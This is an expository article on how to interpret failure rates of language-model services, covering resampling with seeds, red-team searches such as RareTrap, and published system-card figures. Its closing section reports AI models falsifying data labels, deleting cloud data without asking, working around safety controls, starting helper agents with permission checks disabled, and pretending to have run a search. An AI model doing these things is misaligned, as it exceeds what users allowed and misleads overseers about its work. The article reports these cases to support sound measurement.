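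Littlewood and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a second program fails on an input where the first one failed. It is the formula above with programs in place of seeds. The two are equivalent because each seed turns a language model into a different deterministic program, so drawing a new seed amounts to choosing another program at random. Service A is then the exceptional case in which failures are independent.

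Littlewood and colleagues also work through a small invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses. Their figures imply that if one program fails on an input, a second has a 64% chance of failing on it too. They write that seeing the first failure makes us believe that the input "is probably a difficult demand".

Experiments support the idea that some inputs are difficult for many programs. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applied their test to 48 programs written by AI agents. Of these, 27 never failed on a million inputs, while the worst failed on 10,469. The failures were again not independent. Groups of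 programs failed on the same inputs even when different agents had written them in different programming languages.

Those experiments compared different programs, so they are only indirect evidence about different seeds for one model. The study by Broadwater and Broadwater is more direct. In their run with five responses per prompt, 7.5% of the responses were unsafe, or about 2,135. These came from only 771 prompts, an average of 2.77 per prompt. If we pick an unsafe response at random, its prompt will on average have produced at least 2.77 unsafe responses, because prompts with more unsafe responses are more likely to be picked. On average, then, at least 1.77 of the other four responses were also unsafe. A prompt that had failed therefore failed again at least 44% of the time, compared with 7.5% for prompts in general.

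The model was clearly not like service A, though some of this recurrence may come from the automated judge, which could make the same mistake on several similar responses. The failures were also far more common than one in a million, and rarer ones may be more or less concentrated.

### What changes when a prompt fails

The failure did not make the set-up any more likely to get long sums wrong. On the propensity reading, p(x) for the bookkeeper's prompt was the same before and after the failure. On the frequency reading, the operator has moved from the reference class of all uses to the class of repeats of prompts that have failed, where failures are more frequent.

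The result is an average and may not equal any prompt's propensity. In an earlier example, long sums failed once in 1,000 tries and accounted for 80% of the failures, while questions about dates failed once in 100,000 and accounted for the other 20%. The chance of failing again is 0.8 × 1/1,000 + 0.2 × 1/100,000, or about one in 1,250, although no prompt in the example has that propensity.

The same example shows how strong the bias is. The average p(x) is one in a million over all prompts, about one in 21,000 over the prompts that can fail, and one in 1,250 over those that have failed. Arratia and colleagues prove that each of these averages is never smaller than the one before it.

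The derivation doesn't favour either reading. Eckhardt and Lee defined their version of p(x) as a proportion of a population of programs and on the same page called it a "propensity" of programs to fail together.

### Why the first failure cannot identify the service

An operator who knew which service was running could now say how likely the bookkeeper's prompt is to fail again. But the failure doesn't help identify the service. The rate r is the same in all three, so the operator had as much reason to expect this failure from A as from B or C. A test with one response per prompt cannot tell the services apart for the same reason.

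*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) proves that if someone tosses each coin in a set t times, the distribution of the results depends only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, where p is a coin's bias. With one response per prompt, t is 1, so the results depend only on the average of p(x). The chance of failing again also depends on the average of p(x)², which affects the results only when some prompt gets a second response.

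It may seem strange that a failure can change what the operator should expect from the next run without being evidence about which service is running. Suppose the operator starts out thinking that A, B and C are equally likely. Before the failure, the operator should give any particular use a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Afterwards the three services are still equally likely, but the chance that this prompt fails again is

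(1/1,000,000 + 1 + 1/1,000) / 3,

or about one in three. Nearly all of that comes from service B. The operator has learned that *if* the service has prompts that always fail, this is one of them, and has learned nothing about whether it has any.

The rest of the log may help identify the service. If the same prompt appears with a different seed and a good response, the service can't be B, because B's bad prompts fail with every seed. If the prompt has succeeded 50,000 times, C is also practically ruled out, since a prompt with a p(x) of one in a thousand should have failed about 50 times. But a prompt with a particular column of figures has probably never been submitted before. The operator could look for similar prompts instead, but would then have to decide which prompts are similar enough, which is the reference class problem again.

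### Failures in ordinary traffic and failures found by searching

The failure discussed so far came from ordinary traffic, but many reported failures come from red teaming, in which testers or their programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how reliable a system will be in use, and compares the first to driving practice and the second to a driving examination. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, so the number of mistakes in a lesson is a poor basis for estimating how often the learner will make mistakes on the way to work.

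Suppose a tester tries thousands of strange prompts and finds one that fails with every seed. That prompt adds w(x) · 1 to the overall failure rate, and w(x) may be zero. Jones and colleagues warn that optimising for failures can find some that are too rare ever to occur in practice and miss others by searching in the wrong place. The tester's discovery alone is therefore not direct evidence about the failure frequency in ordinary traffic, the count in a batch of customers' uses, or the propensity of the service and its users together.

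The discovery does refute the ceiling, because the ceiling covers every prompt, including those nobody sends. Searching for failures tests a ceiling better than watching traffic does, because the worst prompts may never appear in traffic. Any failure also refutes the claim that the model never fails on that prompt with that seed, however the tester found them.

When a prompt has failed only once, what the failure shows depends on how many prompts and responses the tester tried. If the tester drew 700,000 responses to a single prompt and one failed, the result is consistent with the ceiling, since a p(x) of one in a million gives about a 50% chance of at least one failure. If the tester chose one prompt and it failed within three responses, the ceiling is almost certainly false, because the chance of this under the ceiling was at most three in a million. But if the tester had already tried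 200,000 prompts with three responses each, the chance that at least one would fail could be as high as 45% even if the ceiling holds. A report of a failure is therefore hard to interpret if it leaves out the attempts that produced no failure.

If the tester draws prompts at random from some mix, the formula for failing again holds with each prompt's share of that mix in place of w(x). In the same example, a tester who sends only questions about dates will find failures that recur once in 100,000 tries, whereas failures from ordinary traffic recur about once in 1,250. If the tester uses earlier responses to choose the next prompt, as most automated searches do, there is no fixed mix and the formula no longer applies.

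A usage log can show how much a failure found by deliberate search adds to the overall failure rate. Suppose the tester's prompt always fails, and the log shows that customers sent it 50 times in ten million uses. That prompt alone causes five failures per million uses, so the advertised rate is wrong, even if no customer noticed. If the prompt never appears in a log of 100 million uses, its share of traffic is probably below three in 100 million, and it adds at most about 0.03 failures per million. That share could rise if the tester publishes the prompt. If people trying it out then account for one use in 10,000, they will cause 100 failures per million uses, even though the model hasn't changed.

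Eshra and colleagues make a similar criticism of automated red teaming, which they say reveals where and how a model fails but not how probable such failures are under a prompt distribution chosen independently of the search. Their own method, RareTrap, searches for bad behaviour while keeping track of its probability. It has three steps:

1. The program draws random points and turns each into a string of tokens, using the way a second language model represents its vocabulary. This defines an exact distribution of prompts.
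2. It sends the prompts to the model under test, keeps a fixed fraction with the worst responses, and makes random changes to them, accepting only changes that leave the response at least as bad as the cutoff. It then repeats this with a stricter cutoff.
3. It multiplies the fractions together. If five rounds each keep the worst tenth and a tenth of the last group reaches the target, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁵ × 1/10, or one in a million.

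Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to find prompts that produce extremely long responses from ten open models and from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the open models, they also looked for prompts that produce very repetitive responses. As few as 200 prompts were enough to estimate a failure probability. The models always picked the most likely token, so the probability comes entirely from the choice of prompt, as in service B. The estimates varied substantially with the second model used to define the prompts, and the researchers say they should not be read as rates in actual use. A search can therefore produce a genuine failure probability, but it applies to an operational profile that no group of users has.

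Failures reported in user complaints fall between those seen in ordinary traffic and those found by deliberate search. A user who gets a wrong total may try again and complain only if the second answer is also wrong. The rate of such complaints is proportional to p(x)² instead of p(x). If every user behaved like this, complaints would be a thousand times as common in service B as in C, and a million times as common as in A. Such a complaint, unlike a single failure, is therefore strong evidence for B over the other two, so the operator should ask the bookkeeper how many times they submitted the sum.

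## Rerunning the failure and restating the claim

The operator who found the bookkeeper's wrong total can learn more by running the prompt again. A replay with the original seed comes first because it shows whether the operator has restored the set-up that failed. Resampling with fresh seeds then measures how often the prompt produces the failure, and rewording the prompt shows how far the failure extends beyond the original wording.

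### Replaying with the same seed

If the operator restores the logged set-up and seed and gets the same wrong total, token for token, the log contains everything that determined the response. The operator can then look for the token at which the sum went wrong. Replaying the failure gives no new evidence about p(x), so even a hundred replays count as one failure.

If the replay gives the right total, the original failure still happened. The operator has learned only that something affecting the response differed between the two runs. On an ordinary server, the difference is most likely in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab points out that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

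Rounding cannot explain the difference between the two responses if, where they first diverge, the textbook sampler's random number lay well inside a token's interval or the logged token has a probability of zero under the restored settings. In either case, something larger must have changed, such as the weights, the temperature or the generator.

The operator should also replay a few dozen successful uses from the same hour. If these don't match their logged responses either, the log is incomplete or the operator has restored the wrong set-up. If they all match, the cause is probably specific to the failed use, such as a brief hardware fault.

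A failed replay does not always rule out resampling. If only the batch differed, resamples on the live service still estimate p(x), because p(x) averages over the state of the server. But if the settings differed, resamples would estimate the failure probability of a different set-up.

### Resampling with fresh seeds

If the operator reruns the prompt 1,000 times with fresh seeds, the expected results depend on whether every prompt is equally risky (A), a few prompts always fail (B), or one prompt in a thousand fails once in a thousand tries (C).

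| Service | p(x) for the failed prompt | Expected failures in 1,000 resamples | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| B | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |

A single correct total rules out B, but distinguishing A from C takes more resamples. If an operator initially thought the three services equally likely and none of the 1,000 resamples fails, they should give A a probability of 73% and C 27%. After 3,000 resamples without a failure, C is hard to believe, because it would produce that result only 5% of the time. But exactly one failure in 1,000 is about 370 times as likely under C as under A.

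A real prompt can have any value of p(x). With no failures in 1,000 resamples, the operator can be 95% confident that p(x) is below three in a thousand. With one failure, the 95% confidence interval for p(x) runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180.

These estimates leave out the original failure because it is the reason the operator chose this prompt. Including it would, on average, double the estimate of p(x) in service C. In service A, the estimate would usually be one failure in 1,001 responses, about a thousand times too high.

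A second failure is strong evidence against the claim that no prompt has a p(x) above one in a million. The first failure was weak evidence because it was the reason the operator chose the prompt, but the operator made that choice before seeing the resamples. If the claim is true, 1,000 resamples have at most a 0.1% chance of containing any failure. The evidence is weaker if the operator has run the same test on many prompts.

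The second failure has no such effect on the overall rate. Services B and C both tend to fail again when rerun, and both fail once per million uses. A thousand correct totals would not support the advertised rate either, because they would all come from one prompt rather than from a sample of the prompts people send.

### Trying other wordings

The bookkeeper could have put commas in the figures, listed them on separate lines or asked what they "come to". Zhao treats such variants as different forms of one demand. A simple calculator can ignore the spaces in "17 + 25", but a language model may fail on one form of a request and not on another.

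The operator might write 20 wordings in advance, check that each has the same correct answer, and run each with 50 fresh seeds. If only the original wording fails, the trigger is probably narrow and few other users will encounter it. If most of the wordings fail, the calculation itself is causing the failures. The operator can then change the figures one at a time to look for a number that causes them, like the 2/7 in the golf-ball problem.

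The operator invented these 20 wordings, so the share of failures over them is not the share that users would see. Zhao suggests using records, including users' edits to their own prompts, to learn how people phrase a request. Zhao also warns that two texts can be close together in a model's numerical representation of language even when they express different requests.

### When one failure refutes the overall rate

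The overall failure rate is the sum of w(x) · p(x) over all prompts, and no term in the sum can be negative. For any single prompt, therefore,

overall failure rate ≥ w(x) · p(x).

Suppose a prompt always fails and accounts for one use in 100,000. The overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the advertised figure.

The operator has to estimate both factors. Suppose all 1,000 resamples fail, and the prompt appears 100 times in a log of ten million uses. With 95% confidence for each factor, p(x) is above 0.99 and the prompt's share is at least 0.8 per 100,000 uses. The service therefore fails at least about eight times per million uses.

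The less often a prompt fails, the more common it must be to refute the claim. With a p(x) of one in a thousand, it would have to make up more than a thousandth of all uses. With a p(x) of one in a million, even a prompt that made up all the traffic would not exceed the advertised rate. A small product of p(x) and the prompt's share of uses does not confirm the rate, because other prompts may be failing too.

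The prompt's share of traffic has to be estimated from records that were not chosen because of the failure. Suppose a firm has sent only 100,000 prompts, and one of them failed and fails again on every resample. The firm can't infer that this prompt makes up one use in 100,000, and that the supplier's claim is therefore false, since it is looking at the prompt only because it turned up and failed. If service B's advertised rate were exactly right, about one in ten firms of this size would still have such a failure.

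Most long columns of figures are unique, so the exact prompt's share of traffic is usually close to zero. The same bound works for a kind of prompt:

overall failure rate ≥ share of uses of that kind × average failure probability for that kind.

Suppose long sums make up one use in 1,000. The operator draws 10,000 of them at random from the log, excluding the bookkeeper's, and runs each once with a fresh seed. If 30 fail, the failure probability for long sums is between about 2.0 and 4.3 in a thousand, with 95% confidence. Long sums alone then cause at least two failures per million uses, so the advertised rate is wrong. The bookkeeper's failure did not prove this, but it gave the operator a reason to test long sums.

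### Mistakes that spoil the result

Adding reruns to the usage log can produce almost any failure rate. Suppose the log of service B contains one failure in a million uses, and all 1,000 reruns fail. The combined record has 1,001 failures in 1,001,000 responses, or one in a thousand, although customers still see one in a million. A supplier could make the opposite mistake with service A by adding a million successful reruns, which would halve the apparent rate.

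The operator may also test a service that has changed since the failure. Zhao includes filters, caching and routing in the configuration that a claim covers, along with the weights and the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a safeguard in Fable 5.1 that routes some cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of attacks on coding agents, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Anyone who resamples a failure on such a service has to record which model replied.

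Even the right weights can give the wrong rate if the test system differs from the live one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the released model produced 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the test and live environments rather than from changes in what users asked. They suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the live one, which they have since corrected. They calculate that with a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

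The same study found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, so a log entry that gives only the model's name is not enough to reproduce the set-up.

Fresh seeds have to be unrelated as well as different. The toy generator turns seed 7 into the states 6, 1, 8 and 11, and seed 6 into 1, 8 and 11, so the second stream is the first one starting a step later. If a program takes its seed from a clock that counts whole seconds, 1,000 resamples in 20 seconds will use only about 20 different seeds. In service C, the chance of seeing no failures would then be 98% instead of 37%. If a service stores a response and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives, resampling that prompt would produce no fresh runs.

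When a user types "try again", the model receives a longer prompt that includes its first, wrong answer. This prompt has its own failure probability, so the new reply is not another sample from the original prompt. Each rewording is also a different prompt and needs a separate count. If an operator tries 1,000 wordings once each and three fail, the original prompt's p(x) could still be anything from nearly zero to one.

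### A claim that a failure can bear on

Zhao uses an imaginary customer-support service to illustrate a fuller claim than "one failure per million uses". A language model reads a customer's account summary and the company's policies, answers billing questions, and can recommend passing a case to a human but can't change the account. The company accepts a version of the service only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. The decision holds for a stated population of customers, for a limited period, and only while changes to the service stay within agreed limits.

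A conversation ends when the customer gets an answer, is referred elsewhere, or gives up, or when it reaches a preset limit, and the claim has to specify how each ending counts. Serious failures include giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account information, and falsely reporting that a dispute is resolved.

In Zhao's illustration, the estimated failure probability is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the service. These figures do not show that the true probability is above 2.5%. About 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would produce them. With the same share of failures, about 1,400 conversations would have brought the bound below 2.5%.

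The table sets Zhao's claim beside an invented one for the bookkeeper's service.

| Element | Billing-dispute service | Bookkeeper's service |
|---|---|---|
| Population of uses | A stated group of customers | All prompts from paying customers in one quarter |
| Set-up | A named version, including documents, filters and routing | A named version on the live servers, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95 |
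| Seed policy | No separate rule | A fresh seed from physical noise for each response |
| Unit | One conversation | One prompt and its response |
| Failure criterion | Severity 3 or higher on a written scale | A wrong figure in a requested calculation |
| Per-prompt or overall | Overall | Overall, with a separate ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for each prompt |
| Threshold and confidence | Below 2.5%, with 95% confidence | Below one in a million overall, with 95% confidence |

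Suppose the supplier decided in advance to check 3 million randomly chosen uses. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in a million, just enough to support the overall claim. If the bookkeeper's use is in the sample and is the only failure, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million, and the supplier can no longer make the claim with 95% confidence. To make it with one failure, the supplier would have had to check about 4.7 million uses.

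A supplier has to fix the sample size beforehand, because one who keeps checking until the bound looks good enough will approve too many services that miss the target. Zhao notes that continuous monitoring needs rules that account for repeated decisions.

If the failure was outside the sample, the bound does not change, but the bookkeeper can still test the ceiling. If the prompt's p(x) is no higher than one in a thousand, the chance of five or more failures in 1,000 resamples is at most 0.4%. Five failures would be strong evidence that the supplier had not met the second part of the claim, even if the overall rate was correct.

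### Failure rates that AI companies have published

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of serious misbehaviour in coding work. Researchers took 54,218 past internal tasks, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra write a new one. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the new turns (0.063%) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 turns from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks.

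The 0.063% is a frequency whose reference class is past employee tasks that used at least one tool and whose files the researchers could recover. Because each task was run only once, we can't tell whether a few tasks nearly always go wrong or many occasionally do. OpenAI describes the method as estimating "relative propensities", which is reasonable for comparing the two models. Both received the same tasks, so a different mix of prompts can't explain the gap. But each model ran with its own system prompt, so the comparison is of each model together with its system prompt, not of the weights alone.

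Accounting for sampling error alone, Astra's rate could be between about 0.04% and 0.09%. The figure does not cover outside customers, and the tasks were partly simulated because another language model produced the tools' replies. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

A result in the same system card comes closer to a per-prompt probability. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs (0.17%). If every run used the same prompt, this rate is an estimate of p(x), and it supports a propensity reading better than the coding figure does. Turning it into an overall rate would require knowing how often users send such a task.

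Apollo also ran versions of the task that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, although a rate of 0.17% would have produced about 34 cases. Changing the prompt can evidently change p(x) a great deal, even when the task stays the same. Apollo cautions that Astra often appeared to know it was being tested, and does not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

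Anthropic reports a frequency from actual use. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls, or starting helper agents with permission checks turned off, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", or fewer than 100 per million. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the total number of completions, and the count excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

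The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. A long coding session can contain hundreds of completions. If each of 200 completions had an independent 0.01% chance of such behaviour, about 2% of sessions would include at least one case. In a separate test of attacks on models that operate a computer, Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's results by both attempt and scenario. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), and they occurred in two of the 14 scenarios (14%). One of the two successes was against the older model that had taken over the request.

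The ChatGPT rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* are based only on conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business accounts, programmers' requests through the API, and any conversation with an attached file. If the bookkeeper had uploaded the figures as a spreadsheet, the rates would not have included that conversation.

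None of these methods can easily check a rate of one in a million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used a sample of about 100,000 conversations. A sample of that size would contain no cases of a one-in-a-million failure about 90% of the time.
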